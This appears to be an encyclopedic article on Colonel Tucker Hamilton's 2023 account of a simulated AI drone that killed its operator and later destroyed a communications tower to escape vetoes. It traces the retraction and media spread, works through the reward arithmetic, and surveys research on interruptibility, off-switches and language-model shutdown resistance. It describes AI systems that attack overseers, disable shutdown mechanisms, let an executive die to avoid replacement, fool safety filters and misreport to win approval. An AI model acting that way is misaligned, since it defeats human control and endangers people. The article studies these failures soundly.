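# Tucker Hamilton's 2023 remarks on an AI drone attacking its operator

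## What Hamilton said in London in May 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a defence conference in London about an AI-controlled drone that earned points for destroying enemy missile sites. He said that in a simulation the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes kept it from scoring by refusing permission to strike. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The US Air Force denies that it ever ran such a simulation. On 2 June Hamilton withdrew his claim that one had been run, saying that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment.

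### The speaker

Hamilton came to artificial intelligence from flight testing. According to a conference organiser's biography, IDGA's *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, he earned a degree in aerospace engineering, flew the F-15C fighter, and helped set up an intelligence and surveillance squadron in Afghanistan. He then graduated from the Air Force's Test Pilot School, tested F-15s and their weapons at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, managed F-35 test flights for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and commanded the F-35 test force at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He later directed the Department of the Air Force–MIT Artificial Intelligence Accelerator, a partnership that supplies AI technology to the Air Force and the Space Force.

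In 2022 he took command of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin, which plans and carries out weapons tests on fighters, attack aircraft and helicopters. He still held that command when he spoke in London, and was also chief of AI test and operations. Eglin is a centre for testing drones and autonomous flight, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator...* describes Hamilton as directly involved in Project VENOM, an Air Force plan to use six F-16s that can fly and perform other tasks autonomously. Given his job, an audience hearing him say "we were training it" would naturally assume that "we" meant Air Force testers.

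Hamilton had already spoken publicly about the weaknesses of AI in 2022, while he still ran the Accelerator, in an interview that Defence IQ published as *Interview with Director of the Department of the Airforce-Artificial Intelligence*. The longest extracts in the press are in The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian story. Hamilton said that AI was "not a fad" and was permanently changing society and the military. He also called it "very brittle", meaning "easy to trick and/or manipulate", and wanted people to better understand why software makes certain decisions. In another passage, which The War Zone quotes, he said that AI "will be our downfall" if people handle it badly.

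Brittleness, though, is a different fault from the one in his London story. A brittle system fails because somebody feeds it misleading input. In the story, nobody tricks the drone, and it finds the missile sites correctly. It attacks its operator because of what its trainers chose to award points for.

### The summit and the write-up

Hamilton spoke at the Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society (RAeS), the British professional body for aerospace, held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, the editor in chief and deputy editor of the society's magazine *AEROSPACE*, wrote the long summary from which the story spread, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023). According to their summary, just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates came from the armed services,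 industry, universities and the media. The war in Ukraine dominated much of the programme, which also covered cheap drones, satellites, pilot training, procurement and hypersonic missiles.

Because there were so many speakers, and sessions ran on two tracks, the editors told readers they could offer only a snapshot. Hamilton gets four paragraphs late in the article, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", which refers to the AI system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Below the heading is a picture captioned with the question of whether an AI-enabled uncrewed combat aircraft could "turn on its creators to accomplish its mission". Readers therefore see two references to killer robots before any of Hamilton's words.

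The write-up went online on 26 May, according to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI...*, and on the same day the Royal Aeronautical Society released a podcast in which the two editors rounded up the summit. No recording or transcript of Hamilton's own talk appears to be public, so nearly everything since quoted from it comes from the write-up. The society added a correction on 2 June, which makes copies of the earlier text useful. The software developer Simon Willison posted the central passage on his blog on 1 June (Willison, 2023), and it matches the other surviving copies word for word.

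### The mission and the points

Hamilton's drone was flying a suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) mission. The targets are SAM sites, which are ground installations that fire surface-to-air missiles, and the radars that guide the missiles. Until these are destroyed or disabled, other aircraft cannot safely fly overhead. SEAD is among the most dangerous jobs that fighter pilots do, as Sandboxx notes, so it is an obvious one to automate. Air Marshal Johnny Stringer, the deputy commander of NATO's Allied Air Command, had opened the summit with the lessons of Ukraine, including the importance of SEAD.

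In the story, the drone searches for SAM sites and a human decides whether to fire. When the drone identifies and reports a site, the operator answers "go" or "no-go". A no-go vetoes the strike even though the drone has found a real site. Hamilton gave no reasons for the vetoes in the remarks that the editors printed. In a real campaign, an operator could have many reasons, such as civilians nearby or friendly troops moving in.

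Robinson and Bridgewater write that training had "reinforced" the destruction of SAM sites, and Hamilton spoke of points. Both terms suggest reinforcement learning, although the passage does not use that name. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a scoring rule instead of specifying what the system should do in each situation. They let the system act many thousands of times, usually in a simulator, and after each round adjust it to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score is called the reward, and a penalty is a negative reward, which takes points off.

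People often compare the method to training a dog with treats. *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, borrows a version of this comparison from the news site TechCrunch. A trainer who wants a dog that bites criminals shows it only criminals and gives it a treat for every bite. The dog learns to bite people in general, because nothing in its training distinguished criminals from anyone else.

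### The story in order

As far as Hamilton described it, the drone initially got points only for destroying SAM sites.

In Hamilton's account, the operator approves some strikes and "at times" refuses others. A veto stops the drone from earning points for a site it has found, but doesn't deduct points it already has. Hamilton gave no figures, but as an invented example, if there were ten sites worth ten points each and the operator vetoed three of the strikes, a drone that obeyed would end with 70 points and one that somehow got past the vetoes would end with 100.

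So the drone attacks and kills the operator, who, Hamilton said, "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". In the invented figures, killing the operator earns the drone 30 points, and the scoring rule has no penalty for it.

The trainers respond by deducting points for killing the operator. If the penalty in the example is 50, a drone that kills the operator and destroys all ten sites ends with 50 points, fewer than the obedient drone's 70.

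In the last part of Hamilton's story, the drone destroys the communications tower that relays the operator's vetoes by radio. The new penalty covers only the operator, so once the vetoes stop arriving, the drone's score goes back up to 100. In his telling, the trainers had blocked one way around the veto but left the incentive to get around it. This makes the story about more than a forgotten rule, because the obvious fix has been tried and has failed.

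Either attack would help the drone score only if it could fire without instructions from the operator. If it needed a "go" for every strike, it could earn no points after killing the operator or destroying the tower. Neither Hamilton, as quoted, nor the editors explain what the drone was supposed to do when it received no instructions, and much of the later argument over whether a trained drone would behave this way depends on details of that kind.

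### Hamilton's words and the editors' words

The passage about the drone gives two slightly different versions of the story, first in Robinson and Bridgewater's own words and then in a quotation from Hamilton.

| Part of the story | The editors' paraphrase | Hamilton, as they quote him |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of event it was | "one simulated test" | "We were training it in simulation" |
| What the training favoured | destroying the SAM site was "the preferred option" | "it got its points by killing that threat" |
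| Why the drone turned on the operator | vetoes were "interfering with its higher mission" | the operator "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective" |
| The penalty and the tower | absent | "You're gonna lose points if you do that", and then the attack on the tower |

The word "test" comes from the editors, Robinson and Bridgewater. In the sentences they quoted, Hamilton talked about training and mentioned the simulation himself, so unless they misquoted him, they did not simply misread a hypothetical case as a real one. He told the story in the past tense, with "we" as the people doing the training, and described the penalty as something they added later. The quoted sentences do not indicate that any of this was imaginary. He may have said so just before or after, or made it clear by his tone, and the editors may have left that out. Without a recording, nobody who was outside the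 room can know.

In their paraphrase, the editors also attribute more thought and purpose to the drone than Hamilton did. They write that the AI "decided" the vetoes were in the way of a "higher mission". Hamilton focused more on the points, although he too said that the system "started realising" what the operator was doing to its score.

Some newspapers then confused Robinson and Bridgewater's words with Hamilton's. In summing up his general warnings about AI, the two editors write that it creates "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal". They do not put the phrase in quotation marks, and it comes before any mention of the drone. The Irish Times printed the same phrase in quotation marks, as Hamilton's own description of what the AI did in the simulated test. A reader of that version would think that Hamilton had commented on the results of an experiment.

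### The rest of the talk

The drone was one example in Hamilton's talk about what Robinson and Bridgewater call the "benefits and hazards" of more autonomous weapon systems. Their account begins with the benefits. Hamilton had worked on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, for the F-16. The system compares the aircraft's flight path with terrain data. If it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control from the pilot and steers clear, which can save a pilot who has fallen unconscious. Fear of Landing cites a count by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, of ten pilots and nine F-16s saved.

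Hamilton noted that pilots resisted Auto-GCAS because it took over control of the aircraft. As in the drone story, a machine overrides a human, but Auto-GCAS is designed to do so, and the override saves the pilot's life. So Hamilton cannot have been arguing in London that a machine should never overrule a person.

By then he was also involved in flight tests of autonomous aircraft, including F-16s that can dogfight without a pilot. According to the editors, he then cautioned against relying too much on AI and remarked how easy it is to trick and deceive, almost exactly what he had told Defence IQ the year before. He went on to tell the story of the drone.

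Hamilton drew a lesson about ethics from the story. He told the audience that you can't have a conversation about AI, machine learning or autonomy "if you're not going to talk about ethics and AI". DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga...* (2023) treats this as the purpose of the anecdote. It is a broad conclusion to draw from a narrow example. The failure in the story appears to be an engineering mistake, in which the trainers left the operator's authority out of the scoring rule and then restored only part of it. In his quoted remarks, Hamilton does not explain how he got from that mistake to a conclusion about ethics.

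Robinson and Bridgewater called the example "seemingly plucked from a science fiction thriller". Immediately afterwards, they used the words "On a similar note" to introduce a talk by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, a US Air Force officer on exchange with the Royal Air Force, who was writing short fictional accounts of future operations to make decision-makers think about new technology.

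## How the story spread and what was withdrawn

The write-up went online on 26 May but seems to have drawn little attention until 1 June, when people began posting screenshots of the drone passage on Twitter. One tweet from that day, preserved in Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator*, told the whole story in five short sentences, from the training to the attack on the communication towers. People shared it hundreds of times, according to *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The word "simulation" appeared only in the attached screenshot, so anyone who read just the tweet's text could think that a real drone had attacked real people.

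News sites picked up the story the same day. 98.7 The River (2023), a radio station, credited the Twitter user Armand Domalewski with finding it and retold it as fact. DroneXL (2023), a drone news site, reported "a recent US military simulation" and cited "official statements", though these were remarks from a conference talk. Vice and Insider, which have far larger readerships, also ran the story, according to Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t*.

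Retellings also added claims that Robinson and Bridgewater's write-up does not support. They had described "one simulated test", but Tom's Hardware reported that the drone turned on its controller "at several points in several simulations". In *Rogue Weapon*, an article for the Indian news site Firstpost, Das (2023) wrote that the drone's moves would have been deadly "had it been equipped with live ammunition", as if the test had involved a physical aircraft. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* was the furthest from the original.

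Some people doubted the story from the start. Full Fact cites a BBC report that defence and AI experts were "very sceptical". According to Fear of Landing, a TechCrunch writer found it hard to believe that the military would train a drone with such a crude points system.

### Why it spread that week

Days before the tweets, when ChatGPT was about six months old, leading figures in the AI industry had signed an open letter warning that the technology posed a "risk of extinction" and belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) and a report in Air Force Times both mention the letter in their coverage of the drone story, and Tom's Hardware closes with it. In March, the non-profit Future of Life Institute had published an earlier open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The War Zone noted that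 the signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The letters were about future systems and gave the public little to picture. Hamilton's story had a weapon, a victim and a motive, and it came from an officer whose job was testing military AI. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the remarks might have interested only "a few niche communities". Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought that "high anxiety" about AI might have amplified the story. Neither of them measured this, but the dates are consistent with it. The write-up had been online for most of a week when the extinction letter came out, and the story went viral after that.

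### The denial and the notice

The Air Force's denial came overnight in a statement from its spokesperson Ann Stefanek to Insider, and other outlets began adding it to their stories. Vice's timestamped updates show that it was still treating the simulation as real at 8:37 PM on 1 June. It added the Air Force's denial at 12:55 AM on 2 June and a second correction at 7:30 AM, because the Royal Aeronautical Society had said that Hamilton "misspoke".

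The society added the same correction, dated 2 June, to the write-up. *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), a reader's post on Daily Kos, preserves the full wording. The table shows it beside Stefanek's statements.

| Question | Hamilton, through the society's notice | Stefanek, for the Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| What was the story? | a hypothetical "thought experiment" | "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" |
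| Had the Air Force run it? | "We've never run that experiment"; no weaponised AI tested in this way, "real or simulated" | it "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" |
| What went wrong in London? | he "mis-spoke" | his comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal" |
| Where did the scenario come from? | "from outside the military" | not addressed |
| Could it happen? | "a plausible outcome" | not addressed |

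Much of the notice is the society's paraphrase. It quotes only two full sentences from Hamilton, one about never having run the experiment and one about the "real-world challenges" of AI. The phrase "from outside the military" is part of the paraphrase, so this clue to the scenario's origin is second-hand. Gizmodo wrote that Hamilton went on a "retraction tour" of news outlets, but it quotes only the same two sentences from him. Defense News, whose report Air Force Times carried, asked the test wing on 1 June to speak to him and was told he was unavailable.

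Hamilton and Stefanek both withdrew the claim that the Air Force had run the simulation. Hamilton still maintained that a drone could behave this way, and arguably made that claim stronger. In London he had presented the behavior as a surprising test result, but now he said that the Air Force wouldn't "need to" run the test to see that the result was plausible.

### How the outlets corrected themselves

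Vice made the most visible corrections. Before any denial, it put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual person had died. It then rewrote the headline and opening twice as the statements came in. The War Zone also changed its headline and put Hamilton's correction and Stefanek's denial near the top, but it left most of the original article in place below them, including a question about when "this test" occurred.

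Other outlets added the denial but kept the old headline. The military news site Task & Purpose updated its article on 2 June but kept the title *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, although the Air Force had by then denied this. Tom's Hardware added the denial, then told readers that officials had reversed themselves often enough to leave the question open.

By the afternoon of 2 June, London time, news outlets were reporting the claim and the denial together, as in LBC's *AI drone 'kills' operator in Air Force test which US military denies* (2023). Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) led with the denial, citing a Guardian report of what Stefanek had told Insider.

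Some reports wrongly credited Hamilton with words that the editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, had written. Even Defense One, which led with the denial, attributed the sentence about the drone's "higher mission" to him. Vice and DroneDJ (2023) did the same with the phrase about "highly unexpected strategies".

The original version lasted longer on social media. On 2 June an Instagram account posted a video of a man, identified as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco, describing a drone that "had a mind of its own". Meta's system for catching false news flagged it, and three days later the American site PolitiFact published a fact check by Tuquero (2023), *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that "the damage was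 done" even though the retractions had come quickly.

### Whether the explanations fit together

If Hamilton "misspoke", he said something untrue, whereas if he was "taken out of context", his remarks were acceptable and others left out the part that made them so. By 14 June the Air Force was offering a third version, with a spokesperson telling DefenseScoop that the service had clarified Hamilton's statement "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred".

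Hamilton's quoted words, in which "we" did the training, fit the first explanation best, and the society's notice contains no complaint that the editors misquoted him. His hosts had also believed him. Vice reported that, until the correction, the society was describing a "simulated test", not a live one. Some of the reporting was inaccurate, such as the mention of live ammunition, but the central error was in the talk as the society published it.

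Both explanations could be partly true if Hamilton called the drone imaginary at the start, then slipped into the past tense, and the editors left out the start. Shanahan made a similar guess when he first heard about the remarks. He assumed that Hamilton was describing a discussion of what might go wrong, or a "BOGGSAT", military slang for a bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table. That would explain the "we". But a discussion among Air Force officers would not be "from outside the military", so Shanahan's guess doesn't fit the notice either.

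Hamilton did not name the outside source. Full Fact had no further details about the scenario's origin, and nobody appears to have identified it since. Vice and Tom's Hardware both compare the story to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would do better without humans, because they might switch it off. Hamilton's drone has the same reason to remove its operator. Bostrom's example has no missile sites, no penalty for killing the operator and no communications tower, so if it was the source, somebody added those details.

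### Whether the simulation took place

No public evidence shows that the simulation took place. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force, or organisations that work with it, may have run. Since the original source had backtracked, it concluded that there was "no evidence that the incident occurred as originally described". PolitiFact rated the claim "False", a stronger verdict based on essentially the same statements; Tuquero contacted Stefanek and did not hear back. Full Fact's wording fits the evidence better, because a denial can't prove that nobody ever ran such a simulation. The only evidence that somebody had was Hamilton's statement, which he withdrew.

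The War Zone reasonably doubted the denial, since press officers at Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, especially one run entirely on computers. The site had asked the 96th Test Wing there about it but had received no answer by the article's last update. This doubt weakens Stefanek's statement more than Hamilton's, because Hamilton's two jobs made him unusually well placed to know and his correction covers simulated tests as well as real ones. Both statements concern only the Air Force, so a contractor or university may have tried something similar, although "thought experiment" implies that the source Hamilton had in mind hadn't run anything.

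Some readers suspected a cover-up. Gizmodo described the theory that the test happened and the government wanted to hide it, and said there was no evidence for it. The suspicion has some basis. Hamilton, whose job put him in a position to know about such a test, gave a first-person account, then retracted it within a day of the story going viral, when he and the Air Force both had reasons to want it gone. His explanation also did not match the Air Force's. The statement Stefanek gave The War Zone includes a sentence calling the story a thought experiment, but her statement to Insider, as The War Zone quotes it, does not. Insider may have left that sentence out.

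One would also expect all of this if Hamilton had told a hypothetical story badly and two press offices had rushed to explain it. Favouring a cover-up would require evidence independent of his talk, such as a test plan, a simulation log, a contract or a colleague who had worked on the project. None appears to be public. Hamilton's published account doesn't support a cover-up either, since it gives no date, software name or description of the simulator. It would also be odd for someone hiding a test to tell the public that the result was plausible, as Hamilton did in his correction.

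## Whether a trained drone would behave this way

Hamilton's remaining claim, that a drone could plausibly behave this way, doesn't depend on whether anyone ran the simulation. Part of the claim can be checked with arithmetic, and the rest depends on how engineers build and train such systems.

### The arithmetic

The invented mission again has ten missile sites worth ten points each and three vetoes. The table shows the drone's final score under three scoring rules, assuming that any attack on the operator or the tower comes before the first strike and succeeds.

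| What the drone does | Points for every site destroyed | The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | Points only for approved strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first two scoring rules are the ones in Hamilton's story, and they follow a general formula. Suppose a mission has N sites worth r points each, the operator vetoes a fraction v of the strikes, and killing the operator costs c points. An obedient drone scores (1 − v)Nr and a drone that kills the operator scores Nr − c, so killing the operator pays whenever

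vNr > c.

In the example, vNr is 30, so any penalty above 30 points makes obedience the better choice. But a penalty that works on small missions can fail on larger ones. With 20 sites and the same veto rate, a drone that obeys earns 140 points, while one that kills the operator earns 150 after the 50-point penalty. The incentive to kill the operator also grows with the veto rate, so it is strongest when the operator sees the most reasons to hold fire.

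Neither rule deducts points for destroying the tower, so destroying it raises the drone's score if the operator would veto even one strike. The trainers could add a penalty for this too, but they would have to anticipate every other way the drone could block a veto.

The formula leaves out the missile sites the drone could miss while it flies back to bomb its operator. If it misses three of the ten, it ends with 70 points, no more than if it had obeyed, even with no penalty for the attack.

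### What the story assumes

The arithmetic applies only if the scoring rule awards points for strikes that the operator refused or never approved. Hamilton's remark that the drone "got its points by killing that threat" fits such a rule. That rule would be a strange choice for trainers who wanted the operator to make the final decision.

For the scenario to work, the drone must also treat the operator's silence as permission to fire, even though the human gave the "final go/no go" in the passage Willison preserved from the write-up. A designer might choose this so that the drone could keep working when the enemy jams its radio.

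Somebody would also have to program the operator and the tower into the simulator as things that a weapon can destroy. A simulator for this mission needs terrain, radars, missiles and a drone. The easiest way to include the operator is a few lines of code that return "go" or "no-go", with no location and nothing to hit. Engineers who added a person on the ground, and made the vetoes stop when that person died, would probably have been looking for this failure already and would hardly have been surprised to find it.

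Finally, the drone has to try the attack during training, often enough to learn that it raises its score. Early in training, a reinforcement learning system acts more or less at random, so the drone would have to happen to fly to the operator, fire, and then destroy enough of the sites the operator would have vetoed to noticeably raise its score. Random trial and error is bad at finding long sequences like this. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) found in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that it was inefficient even in worlds of at most ten squares by ten, where the system could only move up, down, left or right. A drone that planned ahead with an accurate model of its surroundings could find the attack without trying it first, but Hamilton mentioned only training and points.

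### Scoring only approved strikes

The obvious fix is to award points only for strikes that the operator has approved, as in the last column of the table. Killing the operator or destroying the tower would cut off approvals and so earn the drone no points, which means its designers wouldn't have to list forbidden attacks.

A different problem remains, because the drone now gains ten points whenever a "no-go" becomes a "go". If the operator relies on the drone's reports to decide, training could favour reports that win approval over accurate ones. A drone might score 100 instead of 70 by failing to report civilians near a missile site, which would be a serious failure even if the operator was never harmed.

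Experiments have produced simpler versions of this. In one task that Leike and colleagues built, a system that was supposed to water tomatoes learned to alter its own view of them instead. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which a system learned to fool the software filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Another option is to compensate the drone for vetoes by awarding ten points for every site it leaves alone on the operator's orders. Obeying then earns 100 points, as much as killing the operator, so the drone gains nothing by attacking. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) traces the idea to earlier work by Armstrong. Compensation would also give the drone an incentive to collect vetoes, for example by proposing strikes that no operator would allow.

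### Scharre's and Shanahan's objections

Paul Scharre, a military AI expert at the Center for a New American Security, agreed that systems trained by reinforcement learning do surprising things. But he told DefenseScoop that this rarely comes from a system "having some higher-level understanding and then turning on its controller". More often, the system takes its directions literally or exploits a flaw in its reward. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris, where the player loses when the falling bricks pile up to the top. The program avoided losing by pausing the game just before the last brick fell.

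Scharre's objection works well against the way Hamilton told the story, in which the system "started realising" what the operator was doing to its score, but less well against the outcome he described. A drone could learn to attack its operator without understanding what an operator is. If it happened to destroy the right building and its score went up, training would make it more likely to do so again, just as the Tetris program needed no concept of cheating. The main difference is that the drone's trick is harder to stumble on, because killing the operator takes a long flight and a well-aimed weapon, while pausing Tetris takes one press of a button.

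Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was blunter, telling DefenseScoop, "Actually, no — it couldn't have happened." He then softened this, saying he didn't think it could have happened the way Hamilton described it. He argued that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". That is a reason to doubt that such a drone would reach the battlefield, but it has little bearing on what one might do in a simulator, where such failures ought to come to light. Emelia Probasco, the former Navy officer at Georgetown, said one of her first reactions to the story was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation".

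Neither expert refuted Hamilton's claim that the outcome is "plausible", and Scharre called the story "a good thought experiment". The claim holds if the drone has a badly designed scoring rule, is permitted to fire by default, and is trained in a simulator that includes its operator. Hamilton stated none of those conditions, and without them "plausible" is too strong.

### Theory and small experiments, 2016 to 2021

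One reader of *When AI goes rogue*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking about Hamilton's correction, gave a common response: "Literally just turn it off." Researchers had been studying why that might fail since well before Hamilton's talk.

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, so going out earns only 0.5 points on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. This reaction to human interference is much milder than the attack Hamilton described, and a drone would be more likely to learn it. If vetoes were common around towns, a drone with limited fuel could score more by searching elsewhere, and it would discover this far sooner than it would learn to attack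 its own base.

Whether a system learns to avoid interruptions depends partly on the algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the value of an action by adding the reward it brings, r, to the value of what comes next, multiplied by a factor γ that makes later points count for less:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next situation s′, and "max" picks the best action available there.
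- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the system actually takes next, even if a human forced it.

Unlike Q-learning's estimates, Sarsa's therefore include the reward lost to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, given enough exploration, ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again. A drone trained with Q-learning would keep trying to fire at every site, stop whenever the operator overrode it, and estimate no gain from attacking the operator. A small change gives Sarsa the same property. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether every algorithm can be changed this way, and left the question open for methods that search directly for high-scoring behaviour.

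*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. In an invented example, a strike has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because a human who can recognise the bad strikes will stop them. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, since a veto gives it information about its goal.

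Hamilton's drone has no uncertainty about its goal. Every missile site is worth its points, whatever the operator thinks, so a veto can only lower the drone's score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot certain of its goal has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human never makes mistakes. Even an uncertain robot may have reason to disable the switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child turn it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result for humans who reason imperfectly, as tired operators with poor information do. With such humans, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

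*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl, 2017) may contain the published scenario closest to Hamilton's, in which a capable enough system learns to disable its kill switch "or otherwise prevent a human operator from using the switch". Riedl called this theoretically possible. As a remedy, he proposed moving the system during an interruption into a virtual world, where it would keep collecting rewards while humans controlled the real machine.

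In the same year, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested this problem in an experiment. Their simulated robot had to cross a small warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, losing a point with every step. The route passed through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption held the robot in place until the run ended. The interruption represented a human switching the robot off to protect other workers. The robot could also take a longer path over a button that disabled the interruptions. Leike and colleagues wanted it to ignore the button, but that wasn't part of the scoring rule.

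The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each, with 20 different random starts, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. One algorithm, A2C, learned to press the button. The other, Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. To get Rainbow's result, the researchers had to change its code slightly so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had chosen. So the theory's protection depends on both the algorithm and how engineers program the veto.

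Leike and colleagues suggested that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns the value of its own current behaviour, as A2C and Sarsa do. Langlois and Everitt later showed that this doesn't predict the result, since one version of Sarsa ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Algorithms that search directly for the behaviour with the highest total score do have an incentive to avoid overrides, including by disabling an off switch in advance. But the algorithms that ignore overrides also fail to learn to avoid damage to themselves, which is a drawback in a military drone.

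The A2C result is direct evidence for the central step in Hamilton's story, because a system trained only on points learned to disable the mechanism that kept it from scoring. But the experiment made this very easy to discover, since the button was a few squares away and there was no person to attack.

### Language-model agents

Much of the newer evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, working as agents that read messages and operate software. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its most extreme scenario, a model handles emergency alerts for a fictional company. An executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the call for help.

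*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at 94%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 wrote before cancelling the alert that doing so "guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe".

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". The researchers had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model would do this in an actual job. The models may also have recognised that they were in a test. Salib points out that they behaved better in the runs where they wrote that they suspected a test,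 so their suspicion probably doesn't explain the high rates.

The scenario does weaken one objection to Hamilton's story, which is that a drone learning by trial and error would have to find the attack by chance. A language model trained on a great deal of text about people, offices and emergencies can infer from a few emails that a particular person stands in its way, without having tried to remove anyone before.

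Other experiments test something closer to an ordinary veto. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Each model had a simple task, and a shutdown mechanism could keep it from finishing. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions.

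Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers an explanation for that sensitivity. The researchers gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems, then warned it that asking for the next one would shut it down. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

| What the instructions told the model about shutdown | Compliant runs, out of 1,000 |
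|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| Allow it | 84% |
| Allowing it takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the model had been trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions, and that the experiment was poor evidence of a drive to survive. That makes the result more like Hamilton's story, in which the drone isn't trying to survive either. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. A commenter on the post argued that developers can't keep forbidding harmful shortcuts one at a time, which is also the problem with the penalty in Hamilton's story.

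Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) moved the test to a physical machine. A language model controlled a robot dog with orders to patrol a room that contained a red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation. The robot dog is the nearest thing to Hamilton's drone in these experiments because it has a patrol mission, a camera and a human who can stop it. Palisade describes interference with the robot's software but reports no attack on the person.

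Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests from its 2025 study. But in new simulations, they found models secretly changing work they had been told to do. They searched deliberately for failures, and they warn against using the resulting failure rates to rank models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases outside staged scenarios in which Claude worked around restrictions during testing and everyday company use, with minimal real-world impact.

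Unlike the drone Hamilton described, which earned points for destroying missile sites, these models received their goals in words, and the experimenters did not train them on the scenario by rewarding them for getting past a human. Rewriting a sentence of the instructions also changed their behaviour. A drone trained purely on points has no such instructions, so to change its behaviour, engineers would have to alter the scoring rule, the learning algorithm or the conditions under which the weapon can fire.

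## What Hamilton and the Pentagon said and did afterwards

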